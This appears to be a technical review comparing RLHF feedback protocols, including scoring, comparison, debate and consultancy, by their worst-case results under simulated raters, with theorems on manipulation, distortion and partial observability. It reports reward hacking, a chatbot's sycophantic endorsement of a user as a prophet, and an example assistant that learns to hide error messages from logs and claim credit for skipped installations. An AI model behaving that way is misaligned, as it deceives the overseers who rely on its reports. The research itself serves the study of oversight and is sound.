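# Comparing human-feedback protocols by their worst failures under simulated raters

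## What is compared, and what counts as a worst case

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Developers use it when nobody can define good behaviour in advance, such as what makes an answer helpful or a summary fair. People give feedback on the system's outputs, and a training algorithm makes the system more likely to produce outputs like those that got better feedback. A protocol is the set of rules for giving this feedback. For example, a person may score one answer, choose between two, correct a mistake, or judge a debate between two AI systems. The rater is whoever gives the feedback, either a person or a program standing in for one.

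Training tends to exploit raters' mistakes. To learn which protocol holds up best, researchers often start without human raters. They make assumptions about how a rater errs and how the AI system exploits those errors, then calculate or measure how good the resulting behaviour is. A protocol that does well with a careful rater may do very badly with a careless one, so researchers focus largely on the worst result across a range of assumptions.

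### From feedback to behaviour

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the standard pipeline into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences, typically by showing a person two answers to the same prompt, and fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. For each pair, training reduces the quantity

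loss = −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) )

where r is the reward model's output and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the chosen answer already scores well above the other. Only the difference matters, so the scores have no natural zero. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model (the policy, in the field's vocabulary) so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model.

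Some pipelines skip the reward model and use a judge's verdict directly as the reward. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had a language model judge each solution to a mathematics problem eight times and used the share of favourable votes as the reward. They kept the judge frozen while training the policy.

The policy learns from approval, but developers care about outcome quality, the true value of what the policy produces, measured independently of approval. Approval and quality mostly agree on ordinary answers, or training would not work at all. But approval is a proxy, and optimisation searches for outputs that get high approval, including those that get it by mistake. A blind spot that affects one answer in a thousand at the start of training can affect most answers once the policy has learned to exploit it.

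The usual name for this is reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines it as behaviour that maximises the proxy while degrading or bypassing the intended objective. In measurements, approval keeps rising while outcome quality stalls or falls. Kenton and colleagues saw this when they trained a policy against their frozen judge with no critic to help it. Reward went up while the share of correct final answers went down. They could detect this because every problem had a reference answer, which they used only for measurement. The signs are less clear outside the laboratory. Lambert cites an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025, after which the chatbot warmly endorsed a user's claim to be a god and a prophet. He notes that preference data can reinforce such behaviour if it gives too much weight to being supportive and too little to being accurate.

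Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the shape of the decline. They let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human and treated its scores as the truth, or "gold". This model labelled pairs of answers, smaller reward models learned from the labels, and the policy was then optimised against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell. For best-of-n sampling, in which the system draws n answers and keeps the one that the small model scores highest, a simple curve fitted the results:

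gain in gold score = a·d − c·d²

Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised outputs have moved from the original ones, and a and c are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = a/(2c), and further optimisation reduces it. The formula was fitted to one family of models and may not hold for others. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that a different, square-root-logarithmic form fits newer models well.

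The failures in the two experiments had different causes. The gold model was consistent, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one, but the smaller model copied those labels imperfectly. In the mathematics experiment there was no copy, and the judge itself was mistaken. A protocol change that helps the rater judge more accurately addresses the judge's mistakes but may do little about imperfect copying.

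### The protocols

In the simplest protocol, the rater sees one output and gives it a single score, such as a number from 1 to 5 or a thumb up or down. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, use a version of this as a simplified model of RLHF. Their judge reads one AI system's argument for an answer and states the probability that the answer is right.

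In pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs and picks the better one. According to Lambert, developers commonly train on such rankings and mostly keep absolute ratings as extra information. Raters can often say how strongly they prefer one answer, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually train the reward model only on the binary choice. The chosen answer may not be good, because both may be wrong and the rater then rewards the less wrong one.

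Demonstrations and corrections come mostly from robotics. A person shows the robot how to do the task, or pushes its arm off a bad path. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how to treat these, like comparisons, as choices from a set of options. In a comparison, the set contains two options, both shown to the person. In a demonstration, it contains every path the person could have shown. In a correction, it contains every push the person could have given, and the learner turns the actual push into a whole path by smoothly bending the one the robot was on. Even switching the robot off is a choice, because the person could have done nothing. This approach requires the learner to guess what the unseen options were.

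Consultancy and debate are meant for questions that the rater cannot settle alone. In consultancy, one AI system argues for an answer, and the judge may question it before deciding whether to accept the answer. In debate, a second AI system is rewarded for arguing against the first before the judge decides. The two may defend opposite answers, or the second may act as a critic that attacks whatever the first has produced. Kenton and colleagues used a critic and set its reward to 1 − r when the system that wrote the solution received r. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) traces debate to a 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues, who also tried it on images with a deliberately limited judge, and consultancy to Michael and colleagues, who introduced it in 2023 as a baseline for debate. The argument for debate is that a system gains little by lying when an opponent can expose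 the lie. But the opponent is also rewarded for persuading the judge, and it may persuade the judge that a sound answer is bad.

### What a comparison has to specify

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the general problem in its *Cognitive Science* agenda. A model's outputs have a true quality that someone could in principle know, but human raters make systematic errors in judging it, and their judgements still steer training. AISI calls this a problem of mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with writing rules that lead self-interested players to do what the designer wants. A comparison based on this framing consists of the protocol, a rater model, a strategy model and an outcome measure. Changing any of these can also change how the protocols rank.

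The rater model is an explicit assumption about how feedback depends on the true quality of what the rater sees. The most widely used one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers option A to option B:

P(A over B) = exp(β·r(A)) / [ exp(β·r(A)) + exp(β·r(B)) ]

Here r is the true value of an option, and β (beta), the rationality parameter, sets how reliably the rater picks the better one. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) note in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences in simulated control tasks, that the rater chooses at random when β = 0 and never errs in the limit as β grows. Between these extremes, the rater is more likely to pick the better option when the difference in value is larger. If A is worth 0.8 more than B, a rater with β = 1 prefers A about 69% of the time and a rater with β = 5 about 98%. Jeon and colleagues extend the formula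 to the other kinds of feedback by making the probability of choosing each option in the whole set proportional to exp(β × its value). The formula is still used, for example in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), which applies it to demonstrations, comparisons and corrections.

The model describes noise. At any β above zero, the better option still wins more often than not, so enough comparisons will reveal the true order. A rater who prefers confident prose to correct prose does more damage, because further comparisons from that rater only repeat the mistake. People also may not respond to total value in the way the formula assumes. In a grid-world experiment, *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) found that a model of how far each stretch of behaviour fell short of the best possible behaviour fitted human choices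 between stretches better than a model that added up the rewards along the way.

The strategy model is the corresponding assumption about what the AI system does to gain under the protocol. Results for consultancy depend heavily on this assumption. Many experiments assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and judges do badly as a result. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) contains the objection that this can make consultancy look artificially weak, since the consultant has to defend an answer it would not have endorsed. Letting the consultant choose its side avoids this, but Sudhir and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct answer over 90% of the time on a sample of school mathematics problems. A protocol tested with it therefore benefits from the model's current honesty, which a later system may not share. Optimising for persuasion also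 affects the results. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), judges became less accurate as consultants were optimised to persuade and more accurate as debaters were. The natural assumption for a worst-case claim is the harshest one, that the AI system finds whatever earns the most approval.

That leaves the outcome measure. Experiments on debate have mostly reported how often the judge reached the right answer, and Sudhir and colleagues have a neat counterexample to this practice. Suppose the AI system chooses its own answer and the judge always believes it. With today's mostly truthful models, that judge would be right more often than a weak judge under any serious protocol, although nobody is overseeing anything. They propose to measure the incentive instead:

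agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false)

The first term uses the probability that the judge gives to the true answer after hearing an AI system argue for it, and the second uses the same probability for the false answer. The two probabilities come from separate conversations, so they need not add up to 1. If the judge believes the honest system with probability 0.8 and the lying one with probability 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms is about 0.29, and the system has an incentive to be honest. The measure does not require an assumption about how often the system lies. It does rely on prompted models to imitate honest and dishonest systems reasonably well, as its inventors acknowledge, and an incentive to be honest does not guarantee honest behaviour. Where a study trains a policy in full, outcome quality can be measured from the policy's own output.

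### Why simulate the rater

With real people, the true value of an output is usually unknown. Lee and colleagues give this as their reason for simulation, since an experimenter has no access to the reward function in a person's head and so can't check the trained system against it. With a simulated rater, the experimenter fixes the true reward first, derives the feedback from it, and can then score the trained system on the true reward directly.

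Simulation also lets researchers vary one fault at a time. The benchmark starts with a rater who never errs and makes a single change, such as a 10% chance of reversing each preference or a tendency to give more weight to the end of a clip. Any loss of quality then has a known cause, which is harder to establish with a human rater who tires, likes long answers and dislikes disagreement. Simulated labels also cost less. Gao and colleagues used a gold model because their curves needed far more labels than they could reasonably buy from people.

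The weakness of the approach is that a simulated rater has only the faults somebody thought to give it. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-learning research from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half of the proposed algorithms had been tested on people other than their inventors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that replacing a person with a language model does not solve the problem either.

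### Worst case, average and regret

Write Q(p, h, s) for the outcome quality that results when protocol p meets rater model h and strategy model s. Let H be the set of rater models that the analyst is prepared to admit, and S the set of strategy models. The worst case of a protocol is

W(p) = min Q(p, h, s), over all h in H and s in S

and a cautious designer picks the protocol for which this number is highest. Decision theorists know this as the maximin rule. It needs no estimate of how common each kind of rater is. The average case does need one, in the form of weights w(h, s) that add up to 1:

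A(p) = sum of w(h, s) · Q(p, h, s), over all h in H and s in S

Regret is a third way of scoring. For each combination of rater and strategy, it asks how much was lost by using this protocol when another would have done better:

R(p) = max [ best Q(p′, h, s) over all protocols p′ − Q(p, h, s) ], over all h in H and s in S

The protocol with the lowest worst-case regret ranks first. Unlike the plain minimum, worst-case regret ignores situations in which every protocol fails equally. Some researchers measure regret against the best possible behaviour, which removes that advantage. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cautions that multiplying a reward function by ten also multiplies the regret by ten, although the best behaviour stays the same. Regrets are therefore comparable only if quality is measured on the same scale throughout.

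A method's average and worst-case performance can differ greatly. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that, in learning from demonstrations, an arbitrarily small error in the assumed human model can produce a large error in the inferred reward. In its experiments with several common biases, however, reward error shrank steadily as the human model improved. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) studies learners that are wrong about which options the person had. One class of mistake led to a maximum regret ten times as large as that of closely related classes. In this class, the person picks the best of a poor set, but the learner believes that better options were available, so it concludes that the person wanted something bad and moves its estimate directly away from the true reward.

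### An invented example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A policy can offer a sound answer with a true quality of 1.0 or a flashy one with a true quality of 0.2. It offers whichever scores higher and picks either with equal probability if they tie. The rater scores each answer at its true quality, plus a bonus b if the answer is flashy. Single scoring uses this score unchanged. The second protocol adds a critic that attacks either answer. The attack lowers the flashy answer's score by 0.5 and normally leaves the sound answer's score unchanged, because there is no real flaw to find.

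A careful rater has b = 0.1. This rater gives the flashy answer 0.3 without the critic and −0.2 with it, and gives the sound answer 1.0, so both protocols yield a quality of 1.0. A flash-prone rater has b = 1.0. Under single scoring, the flashy answer scores 1.2 and wins, for a quality of 0.2. The critic lowers its score to 0.7, so the sound answer wins. The third rater also has b = 0.1 but gives zero to any answer that has been criticized. Single scoring still yields a quality of 1.0 with this rater. With the critic, both answers score zero and the policy chooses between them at random, so the expected quality is 0.6, halfway between 1.0 and 0.2.

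| | Single scoring | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Careful rater (b = 0.1) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Flash-prone rater (b = 1.0) | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Rater who gives zero to anything criticised (b = 0.1) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Worst case | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Average, with weights of 60%, 5% and 35% | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Worst-case regret | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The critic protocol is clearly better in the worst case but worse on average, because flash-prone raters are rare in this population and raters who panic at criticism are common. The critic improves the result by 0.8 with each flash-prone rater and worsens it by 0.4 with each rater who panics, so it improves the average only if there are more than half as many flash-prone raters as raters who panic. A developer who knows the mix of raters has reason to use the average, while one who fears that the policy will end up exploiting the weakest rater has reason to use the minimum.

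The 0.6 figure also depends on the strategy model. If the critic attacked only flawed answers, the sound answer would keep its score with all three raters and the worst case would be 1.0. If the policy broke ties in favour of flash, the worst case would be 0.2, no better than single scoring.

Adding a fourth rater, with b = 1.5, removes the critic's advantage in the worst case, although neither protocol has changed. The flashy answer scores 1.7 without the critic and 1.2 with it, so it wins both times and both worst cases are now 0.2. Single scoring fails once b exceeds 0.8 and the critic protocol once b exceeds 1.3, so the critic helps only with raters between those values. Worst-case regret, measured against the better of the two protocols, stays at 0.8 for single scoring and 0.4 for the critic protocol, because choosing one over the other loses nothing when both fail. Measured against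 perfect behaviour, it is 0.8 for both. A worst-case result therefore has to come with a list of the raters included and a reason for stopping at b = 1.0 rather than 1.5.

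## Mathematical results on the worst case

In the invented example above, the worst case depended on which raters the list included. A theorem can avoid this problem by covering every rater of a given kind, but it needs assumptions about everything else, such as how many comparisons the raters provide and how thoroughly training optimises the policy. Theorists have proved such results for raters who lie to steer the policy, for honest raters who want different things, and for raters who see only part of what the AI system did.

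### Raters who lie to steer the policy

When many people's feedback trains one policy, a rater may be able to pull it toward their own preferences by exaggerating. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses this situation for k raters who each compare n pairs of outputs. Each rater values an output by a weighted sum of its features, and the weights differ between raters. A dishonest rater chooses a false set of weights and answers every comparison as a person with those weights would. The designer wants the policy with the highest average utility across raters under their true weights.

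A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by lying, whatever the others report. For every rater i, every lie and every set of reports from the others, it must satisfy

E[ uᵢ | i is honest ] ≥ E[ uᵢ | i lies ]

where uᵢ is the rater's true utility from the resulting policy and E is the expected value.

Standard methods fail this test, as a small example shows. Suppose answers have two features, detail and warmth. Rater 1 cares only about detail and rater 2 only about warmth. Answer a has 0.5 of each, and answer b has 0.75 of detail and no warmth. If both raters report honestly, a method that maximises average reported utility picks a, which averages 0.5 against 0.375 for b. If rater 1 instead pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, the reported average for a drops to 0.25, b stays at 0.375, and the method picks b. Rater 1's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the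 true average falls from 0.5 to 0.375.

Protecting the worst-off rater does not solve the problem. MaxMin-RLHF picks the policy that gives the least satisfied rater the highest utility. If rater 2 gives both features a weight of 0.5, the method again picks a when reports are honest. The same lie makes a look worthless to rater 1, so the method switches to b and rater 2's utility drops from 0.5 to 0.375.

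A rater's lie can harm the other raters far more than it benefits the liar. In another of Kleine Buening and colleagues' examples, one rater falsely claims to care intensely about a feature that matters to nobody, because the output with that feature also contains a little of something the rater wants. The method picks that output, so the liar gains very little while the other raters lose almost everything they could have had.

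### The price of ruling out lies

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method with k raters has a worst-case suboptimality of at least (k − 1)/k. Suboptimality is the best achievable average utility minus the average utility obtained, on a scale where a rater's favourite option is worth 1. It can reach 0.5 with two raters and 0.9 with ten. Equivalently, the method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average. Collecting more comparisons doesn't reduce the worst-case suboptimality.

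The proof treats the training method as a voting rule, with raters as voters and possible outputs as candidates. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if a voting rule has at least three possible winners and no voter can gain by misreporting their preferences, one fixed voter always gets their favourite. This dictatorship does badly when the dictator's favourite is worth nothing to everybody else and the others' favourite is the dictator's close second choice. With k raters, the dictator's favourite has an average value of 1/k, while the others' favourite averages almost 1. A rule that chooses between only two fixed options can avoid being a dictatorship, but it fails when both options are worthless to everyone.

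Randomness does not help either. A random strategyproof rule must be a mixture of dictatorships and rules limited to two options. Ten raters might each have a different favourite worth 1 and share a second choice worth 0.99, with all other options worth almost nothing. A dictator drawn at random would impose their own favourite, giving the raters an average of about 0.1, although the shared choice would have given everyone 0.99.

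### Using the median instead of the mean

The impossibility proof assumes that raters may rank the options in any order and that the options have no helpful structure. With more structure, a median can remove most of the incentive to lie. Suppose three raters' estimated weights on some feature are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, so the mean and the median are both 0.4. If the third rater reports 3.0, the mean rises to 1.2 but the median stays at 0.4. The third rater can move the median only by reporting less than 0.4, which would push it further from the 0.6 they want.

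Kleine Buening and colleagues build a training method on this idea. It estimates each rater's weights from that rater's comparisons alone and puts a margin of error around each estimate. It then takes the median weight across raters for each feature, scores every policy by the lowest value consistent with the margins, and picks the policy with the highest score.

The method assumes that the policy can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. The best policy then sets each feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if the median is negative, so only the sign matters. A rater who likes the feature already reports a positive weight, and reporting a larger one cannot change the sign of the median. Independence is a demanding assumption for text, since no answer is both very thorough and very short.

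If the method knew the reported weights exactly, it would be exactly strategyproof. In practice it estimates them from comparisons, and an estimation error can flip a sign. With probability at least 1 − δ, a rater's gain from lying is at most

C · κ · √[ (d + log(k/δ)) / n ]

where d is the number of features, C is a constant and κ is larger when the rater's comparisons cover the possible policies poorly. Halving the possible gain therefore takes about four times as many comparisons. Performance guarantees in this field usually need good coverage of the best policy only. This one needs good coverage of every policy, because a lie could steer training towards any of them.

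The bound on the loss of average utility has two terms, where k is the number of raters and n is the number of comparisons from each. The first term comes from using a median in place of a mean and shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. It relies on the median approaching the mean as raters join, which fails in lopsided populations like the one worked through below. The second term grows in proportion to k/√n, so doubling the number of raters requires about four times as many comparisons from each to keep it constant.

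### Weaker guarantees and random dictatorship

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) limits what raters can achieve by lying, but does not remove their incentive to lie. It groups raters by their favourite option. Under its method, a group that makes up a share w of the population can never raise its favourite's probability above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting. This limit is loose, since it allows a group of 20% to reach up to 60%. The paper also proves that standard RLHF has no such limit, because it can give an option with barely more than half the support a probability of 1.

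Random dictatorship would satisfy the strictest limit. It draws one rater at random and does what that rater wants, so each option's probability equals the share of raters who rank it first. Raters gain nothing by lying, because their answers matter only if they are drawn, and then they get their own choice. But Kim and colleagues show that no method can compute random dictatorship from pooled comparisons. Suppose that half of the raters rank three options a, b, c and the other half c, b, a. Every option wins half of its comparisons. A second population, in which half rank them b, a, c and half c, a, b, produces identical data. Yet random dictatorship would give b a probability of zero in the first population and one half in the second. Kim and colleagues' method instead sets each option's probability in proportion to its lowest share of wins against any rival, which would give each option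 one third in both populations.

Random dictatorship can also be very inefficient. If utilities are never negative, picking one of k raters at random achieves an expected average utility of at least 1/k of the best possible, because each rater has a 1/k chance of getting their own best outcome. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) measure utility relative to choosing answers at random, so it is negative for anyone a policy makes worse off than that. They prove that the worst-case loss then has no limit. For example, suppose nine raters each gain 0.1 from one answer and lose 0.1 from the other, while a tenth loses 1 from the first and gains 1 from the second. The first answer has a total utility of −0.1 and the second +0.1. Random dictatorship picks the first nine times out of ten, for an expected total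 of −0.08, while tossing a coin has an expected total of 0.

Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that RLHF on pooled labels can itself amount to random dictatorship. This happens as raters approach perfect consistency, if each rater supplies a fixed share of the labels on every question and the trained model faces the same mix of questions as the raters did. RLHF then becomes strategyproof, unlike the method in the example with detail and warmth. That method estimated how strongly each rater felt and maximised the total, so raters could gain by exaggerating. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, the policy answers at random with probabilities fitted to the labels. A perfectly consistent rater only votes for one side of each comparison, so can't exaggerate the strength of a preference.

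Payment is another possible remedy. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) models raters who work for a platform over many rounds. It defines a rule as truthful if honest reports earn a worker more long-run influence or payment than false ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they consider them impractical in many applications.

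### Honest raters who want different things

Raters who never lie can still lead training to a poor result if their wishes differ. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by a ratio from the theory of voting:

distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility obtained

A method's distortion is the ratio of the utility people could have had to the utility the method gives them, in the population where that ratio is highest. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 4 means that people in that population get a quarter of what they could have had. Each rater has their own utilities between 0 and 1 and chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model, with the same β for everyone. The bounds below are for an unlimited supply of comparisons.

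Suppose 70% of raters value answer *a* at 0.1 and answer *b* at 0, while the other 30% value *a* at 0 and *b* at 1. The average utility is 0.07 for *a* and 0.30 for *b*, so a good policy would give *b*. With β = 20, raters in the larger group choose *a* about 88% of the time and those in the smaller group almost never do, so *a* wins 61.7% of comparisons. Standard RLHF fits a single reward to the pooled data, so it scores *a* higher and trains the policy to give it. The distortion is 0.30/0.07, or about 4.3.

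With β = 5, the larger group chooses a only about 62% of the time. Now b wins about 56% of all comparisons, and the policy gives the better answer. Less reliable raters lead to a better outcome here because people with weak preferences make more mistakes than people with strong ones, so the error rate carries information about how much they care. That information disappears as raters approach perfect consistency. In this population, the winner changes at β ≈ 9.2.

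The median method fails here too, even with many accurate comparisons from every rater. If the feature is "being b instead of a", 70% of raters give it a weight of −0.1 and 30% give it a weight of 1. The mean is 0.23, which favours b. The median is −0.1, which favours a, and adding more raters in the same proportions doesn't change it. In their proof, Kleine Buening and colleagues treat the median and mean as converging whenever extreme weights are rare enough, but the two don't converge in this population. Because the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, it limits the effect of a minority's sincere strong preferences as well as the effect of exaggeration.

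### Bounds for standard RLHF and for Nash learning

Gölz and colleagues prove that some distortion is unavoidable. If each rater provides a single comparison, the worst-case distortion of every method is at least

D = (β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 2.5 for β = 5 and 10 for β = 20, and it approaches 1 as β approaches 0. The proof uses a population in which every option wins exactly half of its comparisons. With β = 20, for instance, about 9.1% of raters could value one special option at 1 and every other option at 0, while the rest value the special option at 0 and every other option at 0.01. The special option then has an average utility of 0.091, and each of the others has about 0.0091. Because the comparisons don't distinguish the special option from the others, a method can find it only by chance. With many options, that chance is small and the distortion is close to 10.

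A protocol could escape this bound if every rater made many comparisons and the designer recorded who made which, because a method could then estimate how strongly each person feels. With several comparisons per rater, Gölz and colleagues prove the bound only for methods that give little probability to an option that loses to every other option by majority. Standard RLHF and the main alternative they analyze are both in this class.

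Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses the win rates between options without reducing them to one reward per option. In the game it defines, two players each choose a policy and score by winning comparisons. The method looks for an equilibrium of this game, which gives a policy that no permitted alternative beats more than half of the time.

Gölz and colleagues show that its worst-case distortion is exactly D, so no method can guarantee better under the conditions of the lower bound. The argument is short. The Nash policy wins at least half of its comparisons against the policy with the highest average utility, because otherwise that policy would beat it. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a simple linear expression limits how often one policy can beat another:

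win rate − ½ ≤ β · (L·U_Nash − ℓ·U_best)

Here U is a policy's average utility, L = 1/4 is the steepest slope of the logistic curve, and ℓ is the curve's average slope between 0 and β. The left side is at least zero, so U_best/U_Nash is at most L/ℓ, which equals D. The guarantee holds for any population and any way of choosing the pairs to compare. It also holds if the designer limits the policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model.

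Standard RLHF has weaker guarantees, and limiting how far the policy can move from the original model makes them much worse. Without that limit, RLHF always picks the option with the best overall win record, and its worst-case distortion is between roughly β and D². The limit can make the distortion grow exponentially in β. In the example that Gölz and colleagues use to prove this, raters mostly compare two options, a and b, with a popular third option that the original model almost never produces. The fitted rewards for a and b therefore mainly reflect how each does against the third option. A tiny minority's enthusiasm for b gives it a better record there than a, although almost everyone prefers a to b. The limit keeps the policy from moving far towards the third option but lets it shift freely between a and b, so it moves to b.

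| Method and conditions | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per rater | At least D, about β/2 for large β |
| Nash learning, with or without a limit on movement | D |
| Standard RLHF, no limit on movement | Between about β and D² |
| Standard RLHF, with such a limit | At least exponential in β |
| Standard RLHF, with such a limit and options paired in a correlated way | No bound |

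The exponential result requires a mismatch between the options raters compare and those the original model produces. If raters compare options drawn from the original model, the known lower bound is only about β, and Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the true value is higher.

Nash learning therefore has a better guarantee than standard RLHF when raters are honest but disagree. It has no advantage in the two-group example, where both methods pick whichever option wins more than half of the comparisons. Both also fail Kim and colleagues' manipulation test, for the same reason.

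### Raters who see only part of what happened

A single honest rater can still reward the wrong behaviour if they can't see all of it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies a rater who sees only a partial record of what the AI system did, such as a log file. The rater forms a belief about the rest and prefers whichever record suggests the higher value. Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything, so it trains the policy to maximise apparent value instead of true value.

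They define two errors. Overestimation is the amount by which apparent value exceeds true value, and underestimation is the amount by which it falls short. They then compare the policy that RLHF favours with the truly best one, and prove that if neither is optimal by the other's standard, RLHF's policy has at least one of two faults:

- Deceptive inflation, where the policy looks better to the rater than the best policy does and causes more overestimation.
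- Overjustification, where the policy causes less underestimation but achieves less true value.

The proof requires that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. Under any policy, average apparent value minus average true value equals average overestimation minus average underestimation. RLHF's policy has more apparent value and less true value than the best policy, so this difference is larger under RLHF's policy, which means the rater overestimates more on average, underestimates less, or both.

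Lang and colleagues illustrate the first fault with a software assistant that may try to install a package and can redirect error messages away from the log. If the log contains nothing about the package, the rater can't tell whether the assistant skipped the installation or hid a failure. A rater who rarely suspects concealment gives such a log a good rating, so the assistant learns to hide errors.

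In a second example, a successful installation leaves no trace in the log unless the assistant turns on detailed reporting, which the rater dislikes reading. If the rater doubts that an installation missing from the log succeeded, the assistant turns on detailed reporting anyway. But if the rater is very trusting, the assistant can skip the installation and still get credit for it.

The natural remedy is to tell the learning algorithm what the rater could see and what they believed. In four small tests, this produced the best policy three times, while standard RLHF never did, although the researchers attributed one of the three successes to luck. The remedy can fail because different goals may produce the same feedback. A successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the rater's choices depend only on the average value of the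 two cases. The algorithm could infer that suppressing errors is valuable in itself, and no number of further comparisons would correct it. When the feedback does identify the goal, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes about the goal.

Direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem. Lang and colleagues suggest changing what the rater can learn, for example by including some expensive evaluations in which the rater has full information, or by letting the rater question the AI system about what it did. Questioning the system only helps if it answers truthfully.

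### How likely the bad cases are

A worst-case bound can rest on a single bad population, however rare, and the available data suggest that some of the bad cases are unusual. Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted individual preferences from four sets of human choices, covering kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. Random dictatorship lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare in each set, even though its theoretical loss has no limit. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on which option was better but differed in how much they cared. They disagreed more about which option was better in the other two sets, but no set contained the extreme pattern used in the proof, in which a few people care intensely and almost everyone else mildly prefers the opposite. The calculation assumed linear preferences, and the samples may have missed rarer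 groups.

Kim and colleagues measured manipulation in a simulation built from 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. By lying, a group raised the probability of its favourite film by an average of 0.061 under standard RLHF, 0.012 under Nash learning, and less than 0.001 under one setting of their own method. A particular group could gain much more than these averages. Their method was less popular in its most proportional setting, winning 60% of comparisons against a random choice of film, while standard RLHF won about 78%.

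The theorems also don't model how training finds the bad policy. Gölz and colleagues assume that the policy can produce any mix of answers to a prompt and that training finds the best permitted one. Lang and colleagues' theorem concerns the policy with the highest possible apparent value, and in their experiments they computed that policy exactly for problems with only a few actions. A language model learns by trial and error, and training may end before it ever suppresses an error message and is rewarded for it. A capable model in a long training run has many chances to discover this behaviour, though, so this is a weak safeguard. Lang and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues in which deceptive behaviour emerged when evaluators had limited information or time.

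## Scripted raters in simulated control tasks

Experiments with simulated robots and vehicles use real training in place of the ideal optimiser assumed in the theorems. A program with known faults judges the robot's or vehicle's behaviour, and an ordinary learning algorithm trains a policy on those judgements. The experimenter then scores the policy on the true reward, which the simulator computes at every step.

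### The six raters in B-Pref

The design goes back to B-Pref, the 2021 benchmark by Lee and colleagues. Earlier simulations had mostly used a rater who never errs. In B-Pref the rater compares two clips of the robot's behaviour, each 25 or 50 steps long, and chooses between them by the Bradley-Terry formula. The value of clip A in that formula is

V(A) = sum of γ^(H−t) · r(t), over steps t = 1 to H

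H is the number of steps in the clip, r(t) is the true reward at step t, and γ (gamma) sets how much weight earlier steps get. With γ = 1, every step counts equally. With γ = 0.9 and a clip of 50 steps, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the total weight, and the first step has less than a hundredth of the last step's weight.

For each question, the program first checks whether both clips' totals fall below a threshold, and declines to answer if they do. If not, it answers "equal" when the totals differ by less than a second threshold. Otherwise it draws a preference from the formula and reverses it with probability ε. Lee and colleagues used these settings to build six raters.

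| Rater | Setting | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0 | Always prefers the clip with the higher total |
| Random choice | β = 1 | Often confuses clips of similar value |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9 | Judges mostly by the end of the clip |
| Mistaken | ε = 10% | Reverses one answer in ten, on any pair |
| Skipping | Skip threshold above zero | Declines when both clips are poor |
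| Equal | "Equal" threshold above zero | Calls clips of similar value equal |

Both thresholds are a tenth of the current policy's average reward over a clip of that length, so they rise as the policy improves. For example, a policy that earns 600 in a 1,000-step episode averages 30 per 50-step clip, so the threshold is 3. The skipping rater declines if both clips total less than 3, and the equal rater calls two clips equal if their totals are within 3 of each other.

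The random-choice rater errs more often when two clips have similar total rewards. With β = 1, it picks the better clip about 52% of the time when the totals differ by 0.1 and about 99% when they differ by 5. The mistaken rater is wrong 10% of the time in both cases. Lee and colleagues scaled the thresholds to each task because reward sizes vary, but kept β at 1 throughout. The random-choice rater is therefore more reliable in tasks with larger rewards, which makes its results hard to compare between tasks.

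### Which faults did the most damage

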